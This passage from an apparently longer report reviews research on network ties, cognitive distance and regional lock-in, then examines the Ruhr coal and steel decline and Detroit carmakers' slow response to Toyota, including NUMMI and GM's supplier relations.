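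One manager at the company told Burt that he did not want his staff even to think about alternatives. He said they would spend two weeks on one only to learn that the existing method was 90% as good. He had a point if the schedule mattered more than the remaining 10%, but a company that reasons this way on every project will seldom learn that an alternative has become twice as good.

A manager may also win promotion as a broker, by being the only person who talks to two departments, but this does not tell us how well the company would do if everyone tried it. In *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, a review of the research, Burt finds more evidence for brokerage than for closure, subject to several conditions. He thinks the two are compatible, and argues elsewhere that brokerage adds the value but closure can be critical to realising it. That seems right for an industrial district.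 A well-travelled owner may bring home an idea, but the suppliers, bankers and competitors whose help he needs have to trust him before they will act on it.

### When ties become too close

Brian Uzzi looked for the right mixture in New York's garment industry, where manufacturers design clothes and contractors sew them. *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks* (1997), based on fieldwork at 23 firms, contrasts arm's-length ties, in which firms deal mainly on price, with embedded ties, in which they trust each other, share detailed information and solve problems together. One advantage of embedded ties was that a contractor might take on an awkward job at short notice and settle the price afterwards, confident the manufacturer would treat him fairly.

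Uzzi also described over-embeddedness, in which firms deal so exclusively with close partners that few new ideas reach them. They may also keep helping weak partners out of loyalty when the money would do more good elsewhere. Grabher described similar dangers in the ties between Ruhr steelmakers and their suppliers.

An earlier article, *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations* (1996), uses the garment workers' union's records of how much work passed between firms. Contractors who concentrated their work on a few manufacturers with whom they had close ties were less likely to go out of business during the year studied. They were least likely to fail when those manufacturers had a mixture of close and arm's-length ties, and more likely to fail when the manufacturers had almost entirely one kind. A contractor can therefore benefit from outside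 connections that only his customers have. The direction of causation is uncertain, because a contractor in trouble may lose his good customers before he closes.

Uzzi and Jarrett Spiro's *Collaboration and Creativity* (2005) found a similar pattern on Broadway. They mapped who had worked with whom on 474 musicals produced between 1945 and 1989. Any network of teams looks clustered because teammates all know each other, so they compared the real network with one built from random teams of the same sizes. They combined this measure of clustering with a measure of how few steps separated the artists. Musicals did best, both financially and with critics, when the combined measure was moderate. Artists had few trusted colleagues in common through whom to share ideas when there was too little clustering, while too much meant that the same people kept using the same material.

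The Broadway study is stronger evidence about creative work than a survey of managers' ideas, because audiences paid for the results. But it covers only one industry, and its measure describes that whole industry in a given year, so the 474 musicals provide far fewer than 474 independent tests. The taste for musicals was also changing throughout the period.

The Dutch economist Bart Nooteboom proposed that such results depend on cognitive distance, meaning how differently two people or firms see the world. As the distance grows, they have more to teach each other but understand less of it. Suppose distance runs from 0 to 1, novelty equals the distance, understanding equals 1 minus the distance, and the amount learned is novelty times understanding. Then they learn 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at a distance of 0.1, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.09 again at 0.9. The best distance need not be exactly halfway, since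 firms with better research staff can learn from more distant partners.

In *Optimal cognitive distance and absorptive capacity* (2007), Nooteboom and colleagues tested the idea on firms in technology alliances and found that innovation rose and then fell as cognitive distance increased, as expected. Distance was more valuable in alliances that explored new technology than in those that refined existing technology. Partners in a cluster who have worked together for thirty years have probably grown more alike. If the finding applies to them, they will learn less from each other than they once did, even if they get on better than ever.

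Boschma applied this reasoning to regions in *Proximity and Innovation* (2005). He distinguished geographical closeness from closeness through shared knowledge, personal ties, a common organisation, or common laws and customs. Each kind can help people learn from one another, but can also become excessive. Firms with identical knowledge have little to teach each other, and friends may stay loyal to a bad supplier. Boschma argued that being neighbours is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning, because other kinds of closeness can take its place. A physical cluster therefore need not become inward-looking. Its firms can have neighbours with different skills, or work closely with partners abroad.

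### Whether good communication makes a group settle too early

In studies of real networks, it is hard to separate the effect of the network from the effect of the kind of people who join it. Simulations and laboratory experiments avoid this problem, but their results disagree.

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 agents trying to solve the same complicated problem. In each round, an agent copied a contact's solution if it was better than its own. Otherwise, the agent tried a small change to its own solution and kept the change if it helped. Agents in networks that spread solutions quickly did better at first than agents in slower networks, but worse in the long run, because they all adopted the same fairly good solution and stopped searching.

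Suppose, for example, that one workshop has a method worth 6, which nobody can improve. A second has a method worth 4, which monthly improvements would raise to 5, then 7, then 10. If the second workshop hears about the first one's method immediately, it copies it and nobody finds the one worth 10. If the news takes three months to arrive, the second workshop has already reached 10, and its method spreads instead. The delay helps only when some methods are dead ends, like the first workshop's. If small improvements led from every starting point to the best method, slow communication would only waste time.

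Winter Mason and Duncan Watts then tested this with real people in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). In their game, groups of 16 had 15 rounds to search a hidden map for the best place to drill for oil. Each player could always see the positions and scores of three others, but some networks connected players through fewer steps, so information could spread faster. The map had misleading local peaks, which ought to have favoured slow communication, but the groups in the faster networks did better.

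Several differences may explain this. People don't follow the simulation's rule, and Mason and Watts found that players' decisions to copy or explore depended on the network, on strategy and on how much higher the best peak was than the others. If one answer is clearly better than the rest, it helps if everyone hears about it quickly. The game was also short, and the fast networks were ahead at first in the simulation too. The experiment therefore does not rule out Lazer and Friedman's long-run effect, but it undermines the claim that fast communication generally harms people who face difficult problems.

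Lazer later worked with Jesse Shore and Ethan Bernstein on an experiment that separates the search for facts from the search for theories. In *Facts and Figuring* (2015), groups of 16 people looked for clues about a fictional terrorist attack and proposed theories about who would carry it out, what the target was, and where and when it would happen. They shared information with their neighbours in the network. When those neighbours were also connected to each other, the group found a wider range of facts but proposed a narrower range of theories.

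A plausible reason for the difference is that looking up a clue a neighbour already has wastes effort, so people who see each other's clues look for new ones, whereas copying a neighbour's theory is easy and feels safe. It feels especially safe if several neighbours agree, even though they may all have copied the theory from the same person.

### Which network suits which task

Differences between tasks explain much of the disagreement. Moderately weak ties work well for passing on a simple fact such as a job vacancy, and it matters little if the acquaintance knows nothing else about the subject. People need closer ties to learn a craft that takes years, or to make any bargain that someone could profit from breaking. If people can recognise the best answer as soon as they see it, they should share results quickly. If a problem has many tempting dead ends and they have a long time to work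 on it, some groups should probably work apart for a while.

Cognitive lock-in belongs mainly with the last kind of problem. Everyone in a steel town could see that orders were falling, but it was hard to judge whether they would recover. Shore and colleagues' result suggests that a tightly clustered group would collect the figures well but struggle to produce different interpretations of them. Their experiment used groups of only 16 people, so applying it to a whole region is a large extrapolation. It still gives a reason to ask what people in a region discussed and with whom, as Sean Safford did for two American steel towns, rather than just how many contacts they had. A map of who writes papers with whom in AI safety can show close groups of researchers, but finding out whether they had all adopted the same theory would require reading the papers.

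## The Ruhr coal and steel region: three kinds of lock-in

The Ruhr is a coal and steel region in western Germany where companies, unions and public officials worked closely together for generations. In *The weakness of strong ties*, a title that reverses Granovetter's "the strength of weak ties", Grabher (1993) argued that these close ties had helped to keep the region in declining industries. Geographers took the division of lock-in into functional, cognitive and political kinds from this one case, so it matters how well the division fits the Ruhr.

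### Sixty years of closures

Duisburg, Essen, Bochum, Dortmund and the Ruhr's other cities grew up around coal mines in the nineteenth century. The population rose tenfold in about 70 years, to 3.8 million in the 1920s, according to *Analyse des historischen Strukturwandels im Ruhrgebiet (Fallstudie)* (Dahlbeck, Gärtner and colleagues, 2022), a case study for the German Environment Agency. Much of the coal went to steelworks and power stations nearby, so the region's main industries were also one another's customers.

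Ruhr coal output reached its post-war peak in 1956 and 1957. CVCE's *Coal and coke output by basin within the Community* lists 128.9 million tonnes for 1956, and Dahlbeck and colleagues give 123 million for 1957. The region then had 140 mines and about 500,000 mineworkers. Early in 1958 the mines began to run short of buyers. About 400,000 miners were left by 1962 and fewer than 100,000 by 1994, according to Potratz, a researcher at the Institute for Work and Technology.

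The table gives figures from Dahlbeck and colleagues for all German hard coal, of which the Ruhr produced about four fifths in 1957.

| Year | Mines | Output (million tonnes of coal equivalent) | Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 173 | about 150 | 607,300 |
| 1960 | 146 | 145.6 | 490,200 |
| 1970 | 69 | 113.7 | 252,700 |
| 1980 | 39 | 87.9 | 186,800 |
| 1990 | 27 | 71.0 | 130,300 |
| 2000 | 12 | 34.3 | 58,100 |
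| 2010 | 5 | 13.2 | 24,200 |
| 2015 | 3 | 6.4 | 9,600 |

The industry lost jobs fastest at first, about 27,000 a year between 1957 and 1970 and about 6,000 a year over the next two decades. The Ruhr's last mine, Prosper-Haniel in Bottrop, closed in December 2018.

The steel crisis began later, in the mid-1970s. Steelmakers across Western Europe could then produce far more than they could sell, and from 1980 the European Community limited their output. Coal and steel companies in the Ruhr cut many jobs in the second half of the 1980s, and steel has kept shrinking since. In November 2024 Thyssenkrupp, whose main steelworks is in Duisburg, announced that by 2030 it planned to cut about 11,000 of its 27,000 steel jobs or move them to other companies. It agreed terms with the union IG Metall in 2025.

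Dahlbeck and colleagues report that between 1964 and 2014 the Ruhr lost nearly 800,000 jobs in industry and gained about 754,000 in services. From 1964 to 1990, however, total employment fell by 7% in the Ruhr, while it rose by 5% in North Rhine-Westphalia as a whole and by 11% in West Germany. Grabher's three mechanisms might help explain this gap.

### Suppliers who worked from other firms' drawings

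The Ruhr's large companies did much of their work in-house from the start. Hassink explains this using Gary Herrigel's comparison of the industrial history of German regions. Baden-Württemberg had many craft workshops before factories arrived, and specialised small firms grew out of them. The Ruhr had no such tradition, so its first industrialists had to make what they needed themselves. When their companies later gave some of this work to suppliers, they kept control of it.

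According to Hassink's account of a 1990 paper by Grabher, this meant that suppliers built to the blueprints of a few large customers and so did little research and no marketing. They therefore had few products of their own to offer when those customers stopped ordering.

Each supplier's decision may have been sensible at the time, but adapting to existing customers can leave suppliers less able to adapt to new ones. Suppose two workshops can make a part for a coal conveyor at 100 marks, and one of them also spends 8 marks per part on salespeople and designers. A mine that has its own drawings will buy from the cheaper workshop. Competition would then eliminate the suppliers best prepared for a change of customer.

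But a workshop can hire salespeople. That takes money and perhaps a few years, not thirty, though some firms would fail first. Functional lock-in can explain why suppliers were slow to respond to the first fall in orders. It can last much longer only if something keeps the old orders coming, as government subsidies did in the Ruhr.

Hassink also mentions a claim that workers whom large companies had looked after from cradle to grave lacked entrepreneurial spirit. This is hard to test, because where a few large companies employ most people, people also have fewer chances to learn how to run a business, regardless of their attitude.

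### Whether people mistook a lasting fall for a slump

Grabher argued that people in the Ruhr mistook the fall in demand for a passing slump. If they did, they had some reason to. In 1954 mines had to cancel shifts because coal was not selling, and people expected sales to recover. They did, and output rose to its peak. When sales fell again in 1958, it must have seemed reasonable to expect another recovery. Goch writes in *Strukturwandel im Ruhrgebiet* that when the crisis broke, people generally assumed that coal output would have to keep rising.

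The early figures were also ambiguous. In CVCE's table, Ruhr output fell by 7% between 1956 and 1961 but was still 2% higher than in 1952. The decline was clearer in employment, as about a fifth of the miners' jobs disappeared in those five years.

The general assumption that Goch describes is a problem for the idea of cognitive lock-in, because people outside the Ruhr seem to have shared it. If ministers in Bonn and economists elsewhere made the same forecast, close ties within the region can't explain their mistake. To show cognitive lock-in, a researcher would need to find that mine managers kept expecting a recovery after well-informed outsiders had stopped.

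By 1963 the federal government had evidently stopped expecting a full recovery. That year it passed a law requiring the mining companies to join an association set up to reduce the number of pits, and it paid premiums for closures. The companies that took the premiums presumably didn't expect to need those mines again soon. Hope of a recovery returned in the 1970s, this time with some evidence, when the rise in the oil price made German coal look profitable for a time.

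The search for a replacement for coal is a better example of a narrow outlook. According to Dahlbeck and colleagues, until the mid-1980s policymakers hoped either to modernise coal and steel or to find one "big solution" to replace them throughout the region. They were used to very large employers and were looking for another one. No single large company or industry could fill the gap, and Dahlbeck and colleagues conclude that diversification was more promising. This kind of error can last long after everyone accepts that coal is finished, because it doesn't depend on forecasts of coal demand.

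### Land, taxes and subsidies

The best-documented local obstacle was land. The mining companies owned a considerable share of the region's sites, and neither the state nor the towns could offer a large newcomer a site without their consent. The companies refused to release land to other large employers until well into the 1970s, a policy known as the *Bodensperre* (land blockade). Opel, which built cars in Bochum, was one of the few large newcomers to obtain a site.

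Councils depended on the companies' taxes and had little reason to object. Hassink describes the companies' fear of losing skilled workers, but that can't have been their only motive. In 1969 the mining companies transferred their pits to a new company, Ruhrkohle AG, but kept their land and housing. Some went on withholding land although they no longer employed the miners. Companies that also had steelworks still had workers to lose, but others may have been waiting for a better price.

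It took the state until 1979, 21 years after the crisis began, to set up a fund to clean up derelict industrial land and make it available to new firms.

Business leaders, politicians and unions settled most questions about coal and steel together. In 1964 members of every party in the state parliament formed a joint "coal parliamentary group" to represent the industry and its workers, and it lasted until about 2005. Hassink quotes Grabher, who called this way of governing a "preperestroika consensus culture", referring to the Soviet Union before Gorbachev's reforms.

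The coalition's main achievement was a series of federal laws that kept up demand for German coal:

- In 1965 the government gave tax advantages to power stations that burned German coal instead of oil.
- In 1966 it offered subsidies to steel companies that used German coal, along with money to soften the effects of redundancies.
- In 1974 it fixed the amount of coal that electricity companies had to take and compensated them for the extra cost. Electricity users all over the country paid for this through a surcharge, the *Kohlepfennig* or "coal penny", until 1995.

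The laws shifted coal sales towards power stations. Dahlbeck and colleagues show that these sales rose from 18 million tonnes in 1957 to 39 million in 1990, while total output halved. According to Hassink, the economists Hamm and Wienert argued that such help did more harm than good because it took away firms' reasons to try anything new.

Spending on technology also favoured the old industries. Between 1974 and 1984 the state put 620 million marks into a programme for mining, and between 1979 and 1989 about 500 million into one for steel. A programme for small and medium-sized firms across all industries received 350 million between 1978 and 1984.

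An account of political lock-in that mentions only the coal subsidies is one-sided, because other public spending prepared the region for work other than coal and steel. North Rhine-Westphalia's 1970 programme had a budget of 31 billion marks, of which only 1.2 billion went on modernising coal mines. Schools and universities received a good deal of the rest. The Ruhr had no university until Bochum's began teaching in 1965.

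### How the obstacles supported one another

A supplier that sold only to mines and steelworks had a strong reason to join them in asking for subsidies. The subsidies brought in more orders, so it could put off looking for other customers, and the longer it waited, the more it had to lose from closures. Continued production also made the industry look healthier than it was. People who expected a recovery could defend each subsidy as temporary.

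The land blockade also gave councils and unions more reason to defend coal and steel. It kept most new employers out of the region, so councils had no other large taxpayers and union members had few other jobs to move to.

The subsidies also tied the two industries to each other. Steel companies had a financial reason to use local coal, and when they lost orders, they bought less coal. Their purchases of German coal fell from 27.9 million tonnes in 1970 to 19.8 million in 1990. Dahlbeck and colleagues cite earlier researchers who called this a "crisis cycle".

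It is easy to describe a vicious circle like this in hindsight for almost any region that has declined. One way to test the explanation is to look at what happened when part of the circle was weakened. The state's land fund weakened the blockade after 1979 while the coal subsidies continued, so if land had been the main obstacle, new employers should have arrived faster in the 1980s. Total employment began to rise in the second half of the decade, but it also rose in the rest of West Germany, and the state was running several other programmes in the Ruhr at the same time. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that land was the main obstacle.

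### What a study of one region can support

Grabher's 1993 chapter presumably came out of his research on networks between coal, iron and steel firms in the Ruhr. His project list at HCU Hamburg, a university, dates that research from December 1987 to December 1990. Case studies like this depend on interviews and documents, which can reveal what statistics don't, such as whether a supplier had a marketing department or why a company refused to sell a site.

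By 1987 coal had been in trouble for nearly thirty years and the region was losing jobs in both industries, so managers recalling what they had expected in 1958 already knew how things had turned out. This weakens their recollections as evidence of a shared misreading. Minutes and forecasts written at the time would be more reliable.

We also can't tell from a single case how much each mechanism mattered. Perhaps the land blockade caused most of the delay and people's outlook very little, or the reverse. Grabher chose a region that had already declined, so his study can't show how many regions with equally close ties adapted without difficulty.

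Dahlbeck and colleagues find that the southern Ruhr, where mines began to close in the late 1950s, is now considerably better off than the north, which still has high long-term unemployment. This fits the idea that delay did harm, but the comparison is rough. The south also got universities in the 1960s, so its earlier closures may not be why it is better off.

### Cheap oil, surplus steel and decisions in Bonn

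The simplest rival explanation is that the Ruhr's coal cost too much. The government had removed import duties on oil, and cheap coal was arriving from the United States. Dahlbeck and colleagues argue that German hard-coal mining ended only because it could not compete with imported coal and other fuels.

Their sales figures support this. Between 1957 and 1970, sales of German coal for heating fell by nearly 40 million tonnes, from 68.1 million to 28.5 million. This was more than the fall in total sales, which was about 31 million tonnes because power stations bought more coal.

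Rising productivity reduced employment further. In 1957 the mines produced about 150 million tonnes with 607,000 people, and in 1970 they produced 114 million with 253,000. At 1970 productivity, they could have produced the full 150 million with about 333,000 people, so about three quarters of the lost jobs would have gone even if sales had not fallen. This estimate is probably a little high, because productivity rose partly through the closure of the worst pits, and more of those would have stayed open if sales had held up.

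Lock-in is a poor explanation of why the mines closed, because no change in the region's networks or outlook could have made oil more expensive. It more plausibly explains why other work was slow to replace the mines, since the price of oil doesn't explain why a company would refuse to let another large employer have a disused site.

Even the Ruhr's slowness in replacing lost jobs is uncertain, because employment will lag for a while in any region with more old jobs to lose. Suppose two regions each create new jobs equal to 20% of their original employment over 26 years. If one loses 9% of its original jobs and the other loses 27%, employment rises by 11% in the first and falls by 7% in the second. Those changes match West Germany and the Ruhr between 1964 and 1990, yet the two regions in the example are equally good at creating new jobs. To find lock-in, researchers have to count new jobs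 separately from lost ones.

The same reasoning applies to steel. Surplus capacity in other countries would have reduced orders for Ruhr steel even if every local company had acted wisely. This does not settle whether those companies moved into other products as soon as they could have.

National policy is harder to separate from regional lock-in, because the two worked together. The federal government wrote the coal laws and had its own reasons for doing so, since Ruhr coal was a secure supply of energy when oil was not. It could also act against the wishes of the region's companies, as when it got the mine owners to merge their pits into Ruhrkohle AG by threatening to withdraw all their benefits.

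Even so, the region could influence the federal government in Bonn. *Steinkohle 2018* (2018), a summary of the German coal association's annual report, says that the industry founded the association immediately after Ruhrkohle AG in 1968, and reviews what the association achieved for the mines over fifty years. Hassink later made this kind of influence part of his explanation. In Valdaliso and colleagues' summary of his argument, strong lock-in is more likely where one industry provides at least 30% of manufacturing jobs, large companies and powerful unions dominate that industry, and the national political system lets people in the region influence industrial policy. The Ruhr seems to meet the last two conditions easily. On this view, people inside and outside the region both contributed to the subsidies, though nobody has measured how much each side contributed. The region was much more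 clearly responsible for the land blockade.

### The case for closing slowly

For decades, unions and politicians in the Ruhr followed the principle that no miner should become unemployed. When Ruhrkohle AG took over the pits, the unions won an equal share of seats on its supervisory board and a rule that every closure needed a plan to protect the workers. Many miners retired early without losing much income. Dahlbeck and colleagues judge that these policies largely spared the Ruhr the social damage that mining regions in Britain suffered. The DGB, Germany's trade union federation, argues that the region could not have coped as well without massive state intervention.

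The DGB is defending its own members' policy, but its argument is good. Miners earned far more than most people could in the service jobs that came later, so a faster closure would have cost them a lot. If voters understood this and were willing to pay for a slower closure, some of the delay was a choice and not lock-in as defined here. But the delay was expensive, and electricity users elsewhere in the country paid part of the cost.

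The defence fits some policies better than others. Dahlbeck and colleagues distinguish measures that preserve an old industry, measures that help people while it shrinks, and measures that prepare for what comes next. Early retirement helped people directly. Making power stations buy coal also protected miners, but it did so by keeping pits open, which protected the companies too. Withholding land from new employers did nothing for miners who were about to lose their jobs, and it reduced their chances of finding other work nearby.

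The people who negotiated the closures also mainly represented those who already worked in coal and steel. A school-leaver in Gelsenkirchen in 1975 might have gained more from a new factory than from ten more years of mining, but the company that would have built it took no part in the negotiations.

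## Detroit's carmakers and the response to Japanese competition

Detroit is in one way a better test of lock-in than a coalfield such as the Ruhr, because a better way of making the same product clearly existed. Ruhr coal lost its market to cheaper fuels, whereas Americans kept buying cars but bought fewer of them from Detroit. Detroit's carmakers took decades to match their Japanese rivals, despite having plenty of money, experienced engineers and a huge home market.

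According to *Knowledge Transit* (Hannigan, 2016), the American car industry began between Boston and Philadelphia, and production had shifted to south-eastern Michigan by the start of the twentieth century. The economist Steven Klepper attributed Detroit's rise largely to spin-offs, companies founded by people who had left successful local carmakers. If he was right, many of the city's firms began with methods learned from the same few employers.

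### The decline in figures

General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler, usually called the Big Three, had 92% of the American car market in 1965. Their share was 45% in 2015 and 38% in 2024, according to *Explaining the Relative Competitive Decline of America’s Automotive Industry*, published in April 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) reports that GM's share fell from 46% in 1980 to 20% in 2009, the year it went bankrupt.

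Nissan and Toyota together had less than 1% of the American market in 1965 and 12.3% in 1980. GM lost money in 1980 for the first time since 1921. Between 1978 and 1982 the Detroit area lost nearly 200,000 manufacturing jobs, 90,000 of them in the car industry.

From 1967 to 1980, output per worker grew by 7.9% a year at Japanese carmakers and by 1.3% a year at American ones, according to research by Lieberman and Asaba that ITIF reports. If we set American productivity relative to Japanese at 100 in 1967, it had dropped to about 44 by 1980. Over the next 13 years the Americans improved faster, by 8.8% a year against 4.0%, which brought the figure back to about 79. American parts suppliers did much worse, falling on the same scale to about 28 by 1980 and about 23 by 1993.

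So the carmakers responded quite strongly, but only after losing a lot of market share, and any explanation has to account for that delay.

### Why managers dismissed the threat

Helper and Henderson divide GM's delay into two stages. Through the 1970s, its managers blamed Japanese success on low wages and poor working conditions in Japan, and insisted that GM's small cars were good. Some attributed the imports' popularity to the odd tastes of people on the East and West coasts, and some claimed that figures showing Toyota's higher productivity were wrong or misleading.

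Helper and Henderson attribute this partly to GM's past success and partly to the insularity of an industry concentrated in Detroit. The insularity is what matters for cognitive lock-in, because an executive whose neighbours all worked for carmakers or their suppliers would presumably have met few people who had chosen a Toyota.

The case for cognitive lock-in is in one respect stronger for Detroit than for the Ruhr. Outsiders disagreed with Detroit's carmakers at the time, and the industry press openly ridiculed GM's claims for its small cars, whereas people outside the Ruhr seem to have shared the region's mistaken forecast.

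Even so, Helper and Henderson can't tell whether the denial came from decades of market power, weak incentives inside the company or biased thinking at the top. They add that the denial may not have been irrational, since many threats come to nothing and large changes are expensive.

By the early 1980s GM's leaders had accepted that Toyota was doing something different. Many observers credit this change to Roger Smith, who became chief executive in 1981. Japanese carmakers already had a large lead. In the late 1980s, according to a study by Clark and Fujimoto, they needed 1.7 million hours of engineering to develop a $14,000 car, while American companies needed 3.2 million. Better suppliers accounted for about a third of the difference, or half a million hours.

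A research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared one assembly plant from each company in 1986:

| | GM, Framingham (Massachusetts) | Toyota, Takaoka (Japan) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to assemble a car | 40.7 | 18.0 |
| Hours for a standard set of assembly tasks | 31 | 16 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | 130 | 45 |
| Parts kept in stock | 2 weeks' supply | 2 hours' supply |

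The second row is the fairer comparison because it adjusts for differences in the work the two plants did on each car. The adjustment removes about a third of the gap in hours, but GM still took nearly twice as long. Two plants can't represent two whole companies, but the engineering study found a similar ratio by a different method.

### What Toyota did with GM's workers

GM had an unusually good opportunity to learn from Toyota. In 1984 the two companies opened a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), in a GM factory in Fremont, California, that had been closed for two years. The factory had been among GM's least productive. More than 20% of its workers were often absent without excuse, and it had a backlog of over 1,000 formal grievances.

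Toyota agreed to take back the entire union leadership. When production began, 99% of the assembly workers and 75% of the skilled tradespeople were former Fremont employees. NUMMI later achieved productivity and quality comparable to those of Toyota's factories in Japan.

The workers' jobs had changed. On a GM line in the 1960s and 1970s, a worker might tighten the same few bolts every 60 seconds for eight to ten hours. Engineers designed the process, and a separate department looked for faults at the end. Toyota specified each movement even more exactly, down to which hand should pick up a bolt, but it also trained workers to do six to eight jobs each and expected them to improve the process.

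Each Toyota workstation had an andon cord, which a worker could pull to call for help with a fault. A second pull stopped the whole line. Stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit, so managers had to trust workers to use the cord sensibly. Workers had to trust that nobody would punish them for using it. With more than 500 different workstations in a typical plant, no written rule could cover every case.

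NUMMI also promised not to lay people off, which many workers doubted at first. Helper and Henderson describe how it kept its shop-floor workers in 1987 and 1988, when it was running at less than 65% of capacity. It sent them to training classes, gave them maintenance work it had previously paid contractors to do, and had some of them help design the process for the next model. Union officials then began suggesting ways to cut costs. Before the promise had been tested, they would have had reason to fear that a good suggestion would get a member laid off.

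NUMMI is strong evidence against the idea that American workers, their union or the absence of Japanese culture made good results impossible, but it was not a controlled experiment. The 99% is the share of the new workforce that came from the old one, not the share of the old workforce that was rehired. Workers who had seen their factory close may also have been more willing to cooperate than those at a factory that was still open. The cars NUMMI made for GM were nearly identical to Toyota's, so some of the improvement could have come from a design that was easier to assemble.

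### Why GM copied the tools and not the relations

For years, NUMMI had little effect on the rest of GM. Jeffrey Liker, a professor who advised the company, recalled in a 2010 radio interview that a vice president had ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of the plant and make his own plant look the same. The manager knew that the photographs would not show workers' motivation or their relations with management.

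Other attempts failed for similar reasons. GM's plant at Van Nuys, also in California, adopted parts of NUMMI's system, improved much less, and soon closed. Some GM factories installed andon cords, but supervisors yelled at the workers who pulled them. At a parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, which Helper visited in 1990, managers asked for suggestions and trained workers to chart the quality of their output. The workers submitted many suggestions and charts, but management had assigned nobody to read them, and the workers soon gave up.

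Helper and Henderson explain these failures through relational contracts, which are agreements that the parties can't fully specify beforehand or prove in court afterwards, and that they keep because they value the future relationship. Suppose a supplier earns $1 million a year from a part and could make an extra $3 million by overcharging for one design change, but would then lose the customer. The supplier does better to charge fairly if it expects ten more years of business, but to overcharge now if it expects the customer to switch to a cheaper rival next year.

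American carmakers usually offered one-year contracts and used as many as six to eight suppliers for a part, so suppliers had good reason to think like the second supplier. Design changes were common, and suppliers often charged heavily for them. Japanese carmakers asked for the change and agreed on the price with their suppliers later.

The American method had once suited GM well. When GM faced little competition and made high profits, suppliers it could easily replace lacked the bargaining power to demand a share. This is a clear example of Grabher and Stark's trade-off between adaptation and adaptability.

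Detroit is not a good example of functional lock-in. GM's relations with its suppliers were short-term and suspicious, not stable and close as in the Ruhr, and it struggled to make them closer. Yet suppliers in both places ended up with a similar weakness, because they worked from the customer's drawings and had less reason to employ their own designers. Who did the designing probably mattered more than how close the ties were.

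GM's past behaviour also made its new promises hard to believe. In 1984 it proposed a union contract based on teamwork, and then a leaked memo suggested it planned to use the contract to cut jobs. In Helper's 1989 survey, American suppliers rated GM best of the Big Three on questions such as whether a customer would help a supplier or switch to a cheaper one. After heavy losses in 1991, GM announced 21 plant closures and 74,000 job cuts, and new managers made suppliers bid again for all their contracts. By 1993 suppliers again felt they could not trust GM.

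The survey is especially useful because Helper questioned suppliers at the time. It shows that trust had begun to grow before GM lost it, which fits the relational explanation better than the idea that managers were simply stubborn. GM did not have most of Toyota's practices in place across the company until well into the 2000s. The practices spread largely because managers trained at NUMMI and at Saturn, an experimental GM division, gradually moved to other posts.

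### Whether Detroit had a mind of its own

In *The Decline and Fall of the American Automobile Industry* (1983), the journalist Brock Yates called Detroit's shared outlook the "Detroit Mind". Indie Auto's *‘Detroit Mind’ led to collapse of U.S. automakers* (2020) summarises it as a belief in large, heavy cars that grew out of a culture of conformity. The companies supplied executives with new cars every few thousand miles, sold their houses when they moved, and got them into the right clubs. Many executives lived in the same wealthy suburb, Grosse Pointe. Management researchers would call beliefs shared across a cluster's firms a macroculture.

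Yates also quoted a former executive at Oldsmobile, a GM brand, who had left to work for a foreign carmaker. The executive said that Americans who could not stand Detroit's conformity had built the dealer networks and marketing that made the imports successful. If this was common, foreign carmakers were hiring away the people most likely to question Detroit's assumptions.

Most of this evidence is qualitative and retrospective. Yates's book came out after imports had won a large part of the market, Maryann Keller's much-cited book on GM came out in 1989, and several of the best stories about NUMMI come from interviews in 2010. People who left a company in frustration are also likely to remember it as narrow-minded. But Yates mocked the "Grosse Pointe myopians" in a 1968 article, when the Big Three still dominated the market, so the criticism was not entirely a product of hindsight.

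Some evidence, however, suggests that by 1983 not everyone at GM shared the same view. That year the management scholar Rosabeth Moss Kanter reported that Roger Smith wanted to return GM to the way Alfred Sloan, its leader in earlier decades, had meant to run it. But she also quoted a GM executive who said that the problem was in Detroit and not in Tokyo.

It is also hard to tell whether Detroit's executives were acting on a belief or a calculation. They said that small cars meant small profits, which may have been true of the small cars they could make in their existing factories. GM and Ford were already making small cars in Europe, so they knew how. A reader of Indie Auto objected that big trucks and sport utility vehicles sell very well in America today, which suggests that Detroit was not entirely wrong about what Americans like. Attributing Toyota's productivity to low wages was a clearer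 mistake, because evidence against that was available.

### Did the cause lie in the city or in GM?

If shared assumptions across the city caused the delay, all three companies should have been slow to respond, and to some extent they were. The consulting firm McKinsey concluded in 2005 that the Big Three had needed 10 to 15 years to learn and adopt lean production, the general name for methods like Toyota's.

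Detroit's carmakers moved at different speeds. Ford took four years to get from a pilot programme to widespread use, while GM took more than two decades to imitate Toyota consistently. McKinsey attributed GM's slowness partly to its decentralised structure, which made it difficult to change every division even after the leadership saw the need. Chrysler needed government-backed loans in 1980, which should have ended any complacency early, but it still went bankrupt in 2009, as did GM but not Ford.

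Some of GM's habits also seem to have come from its own past. In 1922 GM tried to introduce an engine cooled by copper fins. The project failed, mainly because headquarters had forced it on the Chevrolet division. Sloan concluded that GM did not need to lead in design or risk untried ideas, and GM engineers still cited the episode in 1987 as a reason to avoid technological risk. Sloan's caution may be an example of what management researchers call a core rigidity, an old strength that gets in the way of new work.

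Distance from Detroit evidently did not help a factory much if GM was in charge. The factories in Framingham, Massachusetts, and Van Nuys, California, were far from Grosse Pointe, and both did poorly under GM. NUMMI, also in California, did well under Toyota's system. The city may still have played a part, because the executives who set policy for Framingham and Van Nuys worked in Detroit.

Helper and Henderson mention similar mistakes by American steelmakers, by semiconductor producers who refused to believe that Japanese firms were overtaking them, and by Toyota itself, which was slow to react to customers' complaints about quality in 2010. Past success can therefore lead to denial outside Detroit too. Most likely, the cluster contributed to the first delay, which the Big Three shared, while GM's own history and structure explain most of the second.

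### Labour costs and pensions

The most popular rival explanation is that generous union contracts made Detroit's cars too expensive. In 2007 the Associated Press put GM's labour costs as high as $73 an hour, against about $48 at its Japanese competitors. GM's figure included pensions and health care for retired workers, known as legacy costs. By another estimate, legacy costs were about $1,600 a car in 2005.

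Part of GM's legacy cost per car was a result of its decline, because it had to spread the same pensions over fewer sales. Henderson and Helper (2016), in *Relational Contracts & the Decline of General Motors*, calculate that legacy costs would have been about $800 a car if GM had kept its 1980 market share.

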